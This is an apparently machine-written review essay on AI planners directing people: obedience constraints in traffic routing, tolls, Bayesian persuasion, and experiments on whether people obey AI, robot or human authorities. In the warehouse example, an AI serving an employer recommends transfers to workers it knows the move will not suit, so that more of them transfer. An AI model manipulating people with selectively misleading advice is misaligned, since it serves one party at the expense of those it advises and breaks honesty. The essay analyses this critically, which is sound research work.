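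If a share c of the drivers whom the AI sends to the ring road go there, and the rest take the tunnel, the average journey takes 0.5c + (1 − 0.5c)² hours. When c is 0.64, this is about 0.78 hours, so the town gets 87% of the possible saving even though 36% of the drivers sent to the ring road refuse. The first refusals add little to the average journey because, near the best split, the time refusers save almost equals the time they add to other drivers' journeys. The average journey is longer than under the best plan by the square of the share of all drivers who refuse, which here is 0.18², or about 0.03 hours.

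This result is good on average, but the people who comply spend an hour on the road while everyone else spends 41 minutes. If they notice, some of them will switch to the tunnel too, and they will have reason to keep switching until it is as slow as the ring road.

### Tolls, turns and repeated dealings

The planner can change what drivers get for obeying. If they value an hour at $20, a $10 toll on the tunnel makes the two roads equally good when traffic splits evenly, so nobody gains by disobeying. But half an hour in the tunnel plus $10 is as bad for drivers as the hour they spent driving before the plan. The whole benefit is the toll money, $5 per driver, and drivers are better off only if the town gives it back or spends it on something they want. If drivers value their time differently, those who can least afford the toll will take the ring road every day.

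Taking turns spreads the burden without payments. If each driver takes the ring road every other day, everyone averages 45 minutes, down from an hour. That gives drivers a good reason to vote for the plan, but not to follow it on a ring-road day, when the tunnel would still save them half an hour. A promise to take turns doesn't change this unless people who break it face consequences.

Repeated dealings can give people a reason to follow a plan. Suppose the AI draws lots every morning to decide who stays out of the tunnel, and everyone goes back to using it for good as soon as one driver breaks the plan. Breaking it saves her half an hour that day but adds a quarter of an hour, on average, to each later trip, so she gains only if she expects to make fewer than two more trips. This might work for ten neighbours who know one another's cars, but in a city nobody would notice one extra car in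 the tunnel, and ending the plan for everyone because of it would be absurd. Expelling the driver from the plan wouldn't punish her either, because she could then take the half-empty tunnel every day. The AI would need a gate that she can't pass or a permit that it can withdraw.

Learning doesn't solve the problem either. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that a mediator who gives advice can steer people who learn from repeated play towards any plan that meets the obedience constraint. The even split meets that constraint only with a toll or a gate.

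A toll, like any penalty, makes it harder to tell from drivers' compliance what they think of the plan. The amount they pay mostly shows how much they value their time.

### What an AI gains by knowing more than the people it directs

Kamenica (2019) describes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. In the tunnel example, the toll is an incentive, and a wider tunnel would make the journey easier. Information is useless there because drivers already know how long both roads will take. When drivers don't know the travel times, an AI that does can sometimes get them to follow a plan they would otherwise refuse.

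*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to two roads over a mountain range. The valley road takes 2 hours plus x hours, where x is the share of traffic on it. The pass slows with traffic in the same way, but starts from 1 hour on clear days and 2.6 hours on snowy days, which are equally common. If drivers know nothing about the weather, journeys average 2.4 hours. If the AI announces the weather to everyone, drivers crowd onto the better road, and the average is still 2.4 hours.

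The best plan sends 65% of drivers through the valley on snowy days and 25% on clear days, which cuts the average travel time by about five minutes. A driver told to take the valley can work out that there is a 72% chance of snow. She expects the trip to take 2.54 hours through the valley and 2.62 over the pass, so she obeys. But on clear days, drivers sent through the valley take half an hour longer than they would have over the pass, and they would have refused if they had known the weather. The plan works because snow makes such a difference to travel times. If the pass's clear and snowy times still averaged 1.8 hours but were less than 1.2 hours apart, drivers would have too little reason to obey, and the best split would fail.

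If the AI draws lots for the valley road, every driver saves time in the long run, so a driver could reasonably endorse the whole arrangement even though she sometimes loses half an hour. An AI that isn't acting in people's interests can use the same advantage. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. He chooses what to investigate, must report the results honestly, and faces a rational judge who understands his strategy. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but he gets the judge to convict 60% of all defendants.

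The same numbers apply to a plan. Suppose an employer wants staff to transfer to a new warehouse, which would suit 30 workers in every 100. The AI can tell which workers these are from data on similar staff, but the workers can't. A worker will transfer only if she thinks the move has at least a 50% chance of suiting her. The AI recommends the move to all 30 workers it suits and to 30 of the other 70, chosen at random. A worker who gets the recommendation knows it has a 50% chance of being right for her, which is just enough, so she transfers.

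| What the AI does | Workers who transfer | Transfers that suit the worker | Workers who make the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 | 70 of 100 |
| Recommends only transfers that suit | 30 | 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Also recommends three-sevenths of the rest | 60 | 30 | 70 of 100 |

The employer gets twice as many transfers as it would from honest advice, and the workers as a group do no better than if the AI had said nothing. Yet every worker acts rationally, and all those who get a recommendation follow it, just as they would if the AI were honest. So the fact that people follow every instruction, and have good reason to, doesn't show that the plan is good for them.

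Workers who know the AI's motives and allow for them can still be misled, but being harder to convince protects them up to a point. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who hates convicting an innocent person. If a bad transfer hurts a worker twice as much as a right choice pleases her, then on his assumptions she will move only if there is at least a 75% chance that the move suits her. The AI can then mislead only one-seventh of the workers whom the move doesn't suit, so 40 workers transfer and 30 of them are glad they did. But on average a worker is still no better off than she would be without advice, because the AI again gives her just enough reason to follow.

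### When the assumptions fail

The warehouse example assumes commitment, meaning the AI fixes its rule in advance and sticks to it. If it could change the rule unseen, it would recommend a transfer to all 100 workers as soon as they started to follow. The workers would expect this and stay where they were. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where someone has to register a study before running it, as with drug trials. An employer could perhaps come close to commitment by publishing the AI's rule and letting an auditor compare it with the logs. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so if the workers are rational, the AI could get at most 60 transfers by any form of communication.

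Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who can sometimes override the official report without the audience knowing. Suppose the employer can sometimes replace the AI's message to a worker with "transfer". If the chance of this is at most three in seven, the AI can make up for it by being more honest the rest of the time, and 60 workers still transfer. If the chance is any higher, nobody transfers, even if the AI is perfectly honest the rest of the time. An employer who gradually weakens the AI's independence might therefore see no change in compliance until it suddenly falls to zero.

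The AI also has to know what people believe and what they want. Aumann assumes that people start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have learnt different things. If workers will go to the warehouse only when a recommendation is at least 50% likely to be right, the AI can design its advice to meet that threshold. But if it thinks the warehouse suits 30% of workers and they think it suits 25%, they will conclude that its recommendation is right only 44% of the time, and none of them will go. Nor will any go if their threshold is actually 75%. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines a similar problem, in which a prosecutor doesn't know how common guilt is but the judge does.

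A plan that gives people barely enough reason to obey leaves no margin for error about their beliefs. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) measures how far drivers' beliefs can differ from the planner's before they stop obeying. In one example, the planner can recommend only one road, which is better in one state and worse in another. Drivers obey if they think the state in which the road is better has a probability of at least one-third. The planner's estimate is exactly one-third, so a driver who is even slightly more pessimistic disobeys.

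Hu and Ferguson also find a kind of plan that drivers have reason to follow however beliefs differ. In every state, the planner recommends the split of traffic that drivers would have reached on their own if they had known the state. Nobody would regret having followed the plan, so beliefs don't matter. In the mountain example, though, this plan would give up the five minutes that the AI saved by keeping drivers uncertain. More generally, widening the range of beliefs that a plan has to allow for can make the best available result worse, but never better.

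A large group can make errors about payoffs less harmful. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) gives conditions under which nobody could gain more than a small amount by misreporting or disobeying. Few drivers would disobey to save ten seconds. This doesn't help with the tunnel, where disobeying saves half an hour however many drivers there are.

The last assumption is that people are rational, and if they aren't, they lose more than the AI does. A rational worker with correct beliefs is never worse off on average for hearing the AI, because she could always ignore it. If workers do whatever they are told, the AI can recommend the warehouse to all of them, and 70 out of 100 will make the wrong choice, compared with 30 without the AI. If they reject everything it says, they get no benefit even from an honest AI.

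Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on whether people follow plans that meet the obedience constraint. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) reviews earlier studies, nearly all of them on games with two players and two options. It reports that people follow recommendations more often when they understand how the mediator chooses them, when following makes everyone better off than they would otherwise be, and when they trust the other player to follow. In the paper's own experiment, 33 students each chose among three routes 100 times. They were given advice from a plan that met the constraint, along with a star rating based on earlier participants' reviews, and followed the advice about 87% of the time.

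That figure is weak evidence that the students followed the advice because doing so was in their interest. Zhu and Savla had instructed them to follow more often when the rating was higher, and their bonus depended on choosing as earlier participants had, not on getting there quickly. Of the 33 students, 21 said they simply followed whenever the rating was high enough. No group received advice from a plan that failed the constraint, so the experiment can't show whether students would have noticed that they were better off ignoring such advice.

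## Testing whether people obey an AI as an authority

When people have good reason to follow a plan, their compliance doesn't show whether they accept the AI's authority, because they might have followed the same plan from anyone. To test for authority, researchers give people an instruction that fails the obedience constraint, so that everyone would do better by ignoring it, and count how many follow it anyway.

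If an AI tells an accountant to close her files at noon, she may comply for reasons other than its authority. The company may fine people who don't, she may guess that the server is about to restart, or she may want to spare a colleague from having to recover lost work. Researchers can rule out these reasons by removing the fine, choosing an instruction so arbitrary that nobody could learn anything from it, and making sure that refusing affects only the person who refuses. People might still comply out of respect for rules in general, so researchers also have to change who issues the instruction, keep everything else the same, and see whether compliance changes.

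### A rule that costs money to follow

Suri and colleagues tested this with a game called the coins task. A participant sees 20 coins on a screen, each worth $0.10, and one disappears every second. She can press a button at any time to keep the coins that are left. The screen also shows a minus sign, and the rule is to press the button after the sign changes to a plus. This happens after 12 seconds, though she doesn't know that in advance. She gets $2 if she presses the button immediately, but at most $0.80 if she follows the rule.

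A participant who broke the rule wasn't penalized, but she didn't save time, because she had to wait for the remaining seconds to run out before she could continue. Before the game, participants had to correctly calculate what they would earn by stopping at two different points.

In December 2025, 977 people in the United States each played the game online once. In the instructions, 487 read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. In each group, 313 people followed the rule, which is 64.3% of the ChatGPT group and 63.9% of the other. The team had predicted that more people would follow the human's rule. It also tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, and found that the true difference was probably less than 6.7 percentage points in either direction.

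The stakes were low. Each participant's bonus depended on one of four parts of the study, chosen at random. If each part was equally likely to be chosen, the $1.20 that people gave up by following the rule lowered their expected bonus by about $0.30. People who would give up that much to follow a rule from ChatGPT might not follow one that required them to work an unpaid Saturday.

### Why people followed the rule

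Suri and colleagues used a framework called CRISP to explain why nearly two-thirds of people gave up money to follow a pointless rule. In CRISP, compliance (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), which means concern for how one's actions affect others. In the coins task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else gains or loses, so only respect for rules and social expectations can explain compliance. CRISP does not treat authority as a separate factor, so a rule-issuer's authority would have to affect compliance through one of these factors, for example by making people think that others would disapprove more if they broke the rule.

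After the game, the team asked participants what people should do in such situations, how socially appropriate it was to follow or break the rule, and how appropriate others would think it was. Participants also guessed what percentage of the others had followed the rule. The average guess was 68% for ChatGPT's rule and 67% for the human's, both slightly too high. None of these beliefs differed significantly between the groups.

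Participants then said whether they would follow the rule if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it. Their bonus could depend on these answers. In the ChatGPT group, 44% said they would follow the rule if no more than a fifth of others disapproved, compared with 74% if more than four-fifths did. Other people's behavior had a slightly smaller effect, with compliance rising from 44% when few others followed the rule to 66% when nearly everyone did. About 35% of the group would follow the rule however few people disapproved, and 18% would break it however many did. An office that wants staff to follow an AI's arbitrary rule may therefore gain more by showing them that colleagues follow it than by attributing the rule to someone else.

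The team also measured how close people felt to the issuer. Participants moved two circles on a screen, one for themselves and one for the issuer, and the overlap gave a score from 1 to 11. The average score was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for a fellow user. Closeness made little difference to whether people followed the rule. In the ChatGPT group, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to ChatGPT followed it, compared with 61.7% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

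Closeness did predict people's answers about what they would do. Among those who felt closer to ChatGPT, 51% said they would follow its rule if no more than a fifth of others disapproved of breaking it, compared with 37% of the rest. But this doesn't show that closeness causes compliance. The team didn't vary how close people felt to ChatGPT, and it asked about closeness only at the end. People may have felt closer to ChatGPT because they had just followed its rule or said they would.

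### Equal compliance isn't equal authority

The coins task compared an AI with an anonymous stranger on a website who had no right to direct anyone, so the similar compliance doesn't show that an AI has as much authority as a person. In related work, Suri and colleagues found that compliance was also much the same whether people thought the rule came from the experimenter, a supporter of their own political party, an opponent or a stranger. This suggests that most people were following the rule itself and cared little who had set it.

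The result counts against a strong form of algorithm aversion. If people disliked taking orders from machines enough to change what they did, fewer of them should have followed the rule when ChatGPT set it. The result also gives companies some evidence that their staff won't object to an AI setting minor rules, such as where to leave the trolleys, but much less evidence about rules that matter to staff.

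Participants were also only told that ChatGPT or a person had chosen the rule, and never exchanged a message with either. ChatGPT therefore couldn't give them a reason, answer an objection or detect who had disobeyed. The researchers had already designed the rule when they asked a version of ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and 45 of the answers were yes. They had earlier asked 291 people the same question, and 28% said yes. These answers allowed the team to tell participants truthfully that ChatGPT or a person had chosen the rule. Participants also knew they were in a study, so some in both groups may have been obeying the researchers.

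### A robot that asks people to keep working

People find orders harder to ignore when the issuer has a body and a voice. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked volunteers at the University of Manitoba to change the endings of file names from .jpg to .png. They were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. If they tried to stop before 80 minutes, the experimenter urged them on with up to four prompts, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue."

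The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the volunteers and a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a childlike voice for the rest. Of the volunteers with the actor, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot. Two of the researchers wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that people argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and that some carried on even though they thought it might be broken. The researchers had expected people more or less to ignore it.

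The volunteers who stayed may have been responding to people rather than to the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a person in the next room secretly controlled what the robot said and did. The researchers told volunteers that they were helping the engineering department test its artificial intelligence, so a volunteer could have continued as a favour to the engineers. The researchers also noted that people may see a person behind the robot as the real authority.

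The actor was also taller than the robot, had an adult's voice and varied his replies more, so the difference between 86% and 46% reflects more than whether a human or a machine gave the orders. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the experiment, concludes only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human.

Later experiments used other robots. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared robots with different bodies, as well as one that participants knew a person was controlling remotely. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The team found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy, and suggested that its perceived authority might matter more.

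In a more recent experiment at SWPS University in Poland, 63% of people obeyed a robot supervisor and 75% obeyed a human one. Those who worked for the robot were also slower and less effective. Counting only who stays to the end would not show this difference, because someone who renames one file a minute until the time is up counts as fully obedient. If an AI's plan depends on how hard people work as well as whether they stay, a test has to measure both.

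### A robot that orders electric shocks

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s tested whether people would obey orders to hurt someone else, rather than just do tedious work themselves. An experimenter in a lab coat told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, but participants believed the shocks were real, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went all the way to 450 volts.

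Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a robot act as the experimenter for 20 people and a professor for another 20. They used a milder version of the procedure, with ten buttons and a supposed maximum shock of 150 volts, and didn't recruit people who might know about the original. According to the news service Science in Poland, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

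These results show that most people will still obey when a robot replaces the human experimenter. They are much weaker evidence that robots and professors have equal authority. With only 20 people in each group, the true rates of obedience could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The procedure also left little room for a difference to appear. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that 90% of participants also continued to the last button in an earlier Polish study with a human experimenter. If nearly everyone will press ten buttons for any experimenter, testing whether people would do more for a professor than for a robot requires a harder demand.

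### Unethical instructions from an AI boss

In both robot experiments, whoever gave the instructions was running a scientific study, which people may trust to be safe and worthwhile. An employee whose boss tells her to mislead a customer doesn't have that reassurance. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four studies on such instructions in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*. Before this work, it wasn't clear whether employees would resist an AI because they distrust machines or follow it because they think algorithms are fair and unbiased.

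Lanz and colleagues found that employees followed unethical instructions from an AI less often than from a human. They tested whether people's beliefs about how much of a mind a supervisor has could explain the difference. In two of the studies, they compared AI supervisors that seemed to have more or less of a mind, then did the same with human supervisors. In the last study, participants with money at stake showed the same resistance to the AI.

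People may resist unethical instructions from an AI supervisor more than from a human one because they follow AI supervisors less whatever the instruction, rather than because they are more willing to stand up to a bad AI. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were also less likely to follow advice to behave ethically when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. They attribute this to people worrying less about being judged by an AI. People followed the AI's advice more when it was more humanlike, or when they tended to see machines as humanlike.

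Suppose a company replaces its managers with an AI, and staff become 20 percentage points less likely to follow any instruction. Fewer of them would mislead customers or admit mistakes when told to, so the drop wouldn't show better moral judgement. Researchers can test whether people distinguish bad instructions from good ones by giving both kinds to similar groups and checking whether replacing a human with an AI reduces compliance more for the bad ones. Lanz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each studied only one kind, with different tasks and participants, so the difference between their results can't answer this question.

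If worry about being judged explains much of the difference, the difference might also shrink once an AI can act on disobedience. An employee who doesn't feel judged by a chatbot probably still cares about the record it keeps for her manager. People could therefore show less of the resistance that Lanz and colleagues found if the AI reports refusals, even if it doesn't seem to have any more of a mind.

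### Agreeing with an AI's moral judgement

An AI can also influence people without telling them to do anything. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. For 12 of these, the researchers had participants hear an answer that went against what most people in their culture would say.

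The researchers divided participants into four groups. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. A second group answered on a video call with six actors, who posed as participants and all gave the same scripted answer. A third group heard a prerecorded answer in a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI's. In the fourth group, the voice also gave a sentence or two of reasons, such as minimising harm. Each participant answered aloud and then on a private form.

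The clearest finding is that 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones in the group with six actors, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People went along with a human majority in public and disagreed on paper, but didn't hide their disagreement from an AI. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation. One participant asked what the AI was going to do to him, and added, "A crowd might judge me."

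Venerina and colleagues also conclude that an AI that gives reasons changes people's answers about as much as a human majority does. On their index, where they say a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Chance could explain the gap between 1.23 and 1.12.

These scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the index measures how far a person's answers were from "predicted" answers taken from the control group. But the researchers had scripted the AI and the actors to contradict the control group. If the paper describes the index correctly, a low score would mean that someone had resisted the script, and it would mean conformity only if the predicted answers were actually the scripted ones. The share of answers that matched the script would be a clearer measure.

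Even if the index measures what the team says it does, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because it sets one AI that gave reasons against six people who gave none. A person who gave the same reasons might have had even more influence. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's reasons may change people's minds more lastingly than social pressure does, but participants filled in the forms in the same session. The researchers would have to ask the same questions again weeks later to show a lasting change. Being persuaded by an argument also isn't obedience, because the argument might have worked just as well from someone with no authority.

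### What a questionnaire can measure

Asking people how obedient they are would be much easier than staging these scenes. *When Humans Obey AI* presents the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-item questionnaire developed in six studies with 972 people in total. It measures rough equivalents of legitimacy and obedience: how far people see AI as a legitimate authority and how far they defer to it. Someone can score high on one and low on the other.

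People who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others, and people who retook the test a week later got similar scores. These results show that the scale measures something stable, but not that it measures obedience. High scorers were also less open and agreeable, thought less critically when using AI, were more likely to see it as humanlike, and scored higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. The paper suggests that some people obey an AI because they are inclined to conform and submit, and others because they want to dominate or exploit. But an employee of the second sort may follow an AI's order to cheat because she wanted to cheat anyway and now has an excuse, which would be compliance without obedience.

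In the sixth study, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Those with higher scores were more dishonest. Unlike in the coins task, participants dealt with a working AI. But people usually earn more by lying in dice games of this kind, so self-interest could also explain the cheating. People with Dark Triad traits might also cheat more whatever the chatbot tells them. To separate these explanations, the chatbot could tell another group to report their rolls honestly. If the scale measures obedience, high scorers in that group should cheat less than the others.

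A questionnaire can compare how deferential people are to AI, or show whether a workforce becomes more deferential from one year to the next. It can't predict how many people will follow a given plan, because that also depends on what the plan requires people to do, and because someone who agrees that AI systems deserve obedience may be thinking of simple instructions, such as a satnav's directions.

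### Why the results differ

The experiments compare AI systems and robots with very different people, and ask participants for very different things.

| Experiment | What following meant | Human issuer | Followed the human | Followed the AI or robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Giving up $1.20 | Anonymous stranger | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Cormier and colleagues | 80 minutes of renaming files | Actor in a lab coat | 86% | 46% |
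| Grzyb and colleagues | Ten supposed electric shocks to someone else | Professor | 90% | 90% |

How much people give up by obeying may explain part of the pattern. When they lose only a few cents, they can follow a rule out of habit, and it hardly matters who issued it. Over 80 minutes, they have time to question why they are obeying a small robot. But these two experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could test the idea directly by running the coins task with coins worth $0.10, $1 and $10, and checking whether the difference between obedience to ChatGPT and obedience to a human grows with the value of the coins.

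The shock experiment has the highest obedience rates in the table, even though harm to others ought to make people more reluctant. One reason may be that the victim was in another room. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience in Milgram's experiments depended on how close the participant was to the victim and how directly the participant had to act. Dariusz Dolinski, who co-wrote the robot study, has since tested 40 people in each of four conditions. He found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present and less when the victim was. A security guard is more likely to obey an AI's instruction to keep a door locked if the people behind the door are two floors down than if he can hear them knocking.

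Robots' physical presence also limits what experiments with them can show about software. If people obey an experimenter in the room more than one at a distance, they may obey a robot at the next desk more than an AI that sends text messages. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that the type of robot body made no difference, but that finding doesn't cover an AI with no body.

Whether people obey also depends on where they think the issuer's authority comes from. Saunderson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which comes from control over things like rewards and punishments. The shopkeeping agent Luna has plenty of formal authority, but its employer holds most of the real authority. In an experiment the university describes, Saunderson had a robot help 32 volunteers with simple tasks. The robot was the experimenter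 for some volunteers, and Saunderson was the experimenter for the others. People were more likely to follow the robot's suggestions when it wasn't in charge.

In other experiments, though, authority increased influence. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites one in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, and another in which people who worked with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. A title may help the person or machine giving instructions if people accept that it is deserved, and cause resentment if they don't.

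Participants may not believe what the researchers tell them. If people in a Milgram-type study suspect that the shocks are fake, they can press every button without thinking they are hurting anyone, and the study overstates how far they would go. If they suspect that a person is controlling the robot that gives the orders, they may be obeying that person. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoids the first problem by using real shocks. Volunteers work in pairs and take turns giving each other mildly painful shocks on the experimenter's orders, so they know that the shocks hurt. As of 2026, the second problem is becoming easier to avoid because researchers can have a real AI system give the orders.

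### A checklist for a sound test

An organisation that wants to know whether people would obey its planning AI can design a test with the following steps.

1. **Make following costly and refusing free.** Tell people that there is no penalty, and check that they believe it. Use more than one level of cost, since people who give up $1 may not give up an hour.
2. **Choose an instruction that tells people nothing useful.** If the AI tells staff to use the back stairs, they may assume that it knows something about the front ones.
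3. **Include a group that gets no instruction.** Only compliance above that group's level can be due to the instruction.
4. **Compare the AI with people of different standing.** One group should hear from a stranger and another from someone with a recognised right to direct them, such as their manager. An AI that does no better than the stranger has no special authority.
5. **Keep the delivery the same.** The AI and the human issuers should use the same words, reasons and means of contact. If the manager comes to people's desks and the AI sends a text, the test can't separate authority from presence.
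6. **Use a working AI.** It should be able to answer questions and objections as it would in practice. A label can't be persistent, and persistence may be what wears people down.
7. **Give good and bad instructions.** An order to hide a fault and an order to report one will show whether people are judging what the AI says or just discounting all of it. Any harm should be mild and real, or else something that participants can agree to beforehand.
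8. **Leave room for a difference, and test enough people.** If a pilot shows that 90% of people follow everybody, make the instruction harder. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, a test needs nearly 400 people in each group. With 20 in each, it would probably miss anything smaller than about 40 percentage points.
9. **Ask people afterwards why they did what they did.** They should say who they thought was giving the orders and whether they believed in the set-up. They should also be able to say privately whether they agreed with the instruction, because people who obey in public may disagree on paper.

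## Testing whether people stop following an AI that is wrong

Experiments on authority count how many people follow an instruction, but that count doesn't show whether the same people would notice a bad instruction and stop. To find out, researchers need to know which instructions were wrong and count separately how many people followed them.

### Splitting compliance by whether the AI was right

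Suppose an AI advises the staff of a sorting office whether to open each of 100 parcels or let it through, and it is right about 80. Ana follows 90% of its suggestions, whether they are right or wrong, so she follows 72 of the 80 correct suggestions and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong suggestion gives the right answer because there are only two options, so she gets 72 + 2 = 74 parcels right. Ben follows 95% of the correct suggestions and half of the wrong ones, so he gets 76 + 10 = 86 right.

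| | Correct suggestions followed (of 80) | Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | All suggestions followed (of 100) | Parcels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone who follows everything** | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| **Ana** | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| **Ben** | 76 | 10 | 86 | 86 |

Ben does much better than Ana because he is better at spotting errors, not because he complies less. If Ana cut her compliance to Ben's rate of 86% without getting any better at spotting errors, she would get only about 72 parcels right, while Ben gets 86.

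Ana would also do better if she followed every suggestion without thinking. Checking the AI helps only if a person rejects more wrong suggestions than correct ones. Since this AI makes four times as many correct suggestions as wrong ones, she has to reject wrong ones at more than four times the rate of correct ones. If the AI were right about 98 of the 100 parcels, she would have to reject wrong ones at more than 49 times the rate. As an AI gets better, it becomes harder to improve on, and people see fewer errors to practise on.

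This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are. Opening a harmless parcel wastes a minute, while letting a dangerous one through could kill someone. Ana may be right to overrule the AI often when it tells her to let a parcel through, even if she gets fewer parcels right as a result.

### Following a robot in a mock emergency

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead people to a meeting room to fill in a survey. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had just seen it guide them poorly.

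Those failures were obvious. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot led some people into the wrong room and went in a circle twice. In other runs it stopped moving, and an experimenter told people that it had broken down. The team tested 42 volunteers in all and expected those who had seen the robot fail to ignore it in the fire, but none of them ignored it from the start.

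This is good evidence that people forgive a robot's earlier mistakes, but weaker evidence that they follow directions they can see are wrong. The smoke was in the hallway participants had entered through, so leaving by a back exit may have seemed sensible.

In a smaller test with six people, the robot made a clearer error. It pointed to a dark room with a couch partly blocking the doorway. Gizmodo reports that two people squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. Six people are too few to estimate how often people would follow such a direction. The two who stayed beside the robot didn't follow it, but they might still have died in a real fire.

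A team at the University of California, Merced, has since tested far more people in virtual reality. A robot took students around a virtual building, lost its way twice and admitted it. Then a fire or a shooting began. *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, in the Turlock Journal, reports that "nearly three out of five" students followed the robot into danger. *За роботом хоть в огонь*, in the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня, reports that 298 students took part and that 59% of those who got dangerous instructions followed them.

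For other students, the robot switched itself off when the emergency began. All of them escaped or hid, according to *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Insight. Because these students could find safety without help, the robot's instructions probably account for nearly all of the 59%.

The 59%, though, is only the share of people who followed a wrong instruction, and there is no matching figure for right ones. If 60% would have followed the same robot along a safe route, the students weren't telling good directions from bad. If everyone would have, then two in five spotted the danger and acted on it, which is a much better result.

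Students may also have followed because they thought the experiment required it. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023), the team's plan for the study, describes steps meant to prevent this. In the plan, the robot tells students that they can go anywhere, follows them while they explore for two minutes, asks them to lead the way out of the first building, and tells them that any exit they can see will work. When the shooting starts in the second building, students see other people flee through nearby exits before the robot tries to lead them to a distant one near the gunman.

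The plan defines overtrust as underestimating how harmful it would be to follow a robot's recommendation, or how likely the recommendation is to be faulty. But the team measures overtrust by whether people follow the robot. A student who thinks the robot is probably lost but follows it out of curiosity would count as overtrusting it under this measure, though she doesn't meet the definition.

### What "changed their minds" meant in the drone experiments

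*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people treat an AI's advice over several decisions, rather than a single decision such as following a robot down a corridor. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times.

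The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its advice was random, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Disagreements in which people switched | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after a disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

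UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release, described these results as about two-thirds of people letting a robot change their minds, but the percentages in the paper are shares of disagreements, not of people. The robot disagreed with each participant about six times, so two-thirds could mean that everyone gave way four times out of six, or that two-thirds of people always gave way and the rest never did. The difference matters to anyone planning around refusals, because only the second group contains people who would reliably object.

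"Changed their minds" is also too strong for the first experiment. People who switched to the robot's suggestion were no more confident in it than they had been in their first answer. Their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before switching and 48 after. In the second experiment, it rose slightly, from 50 to 54.

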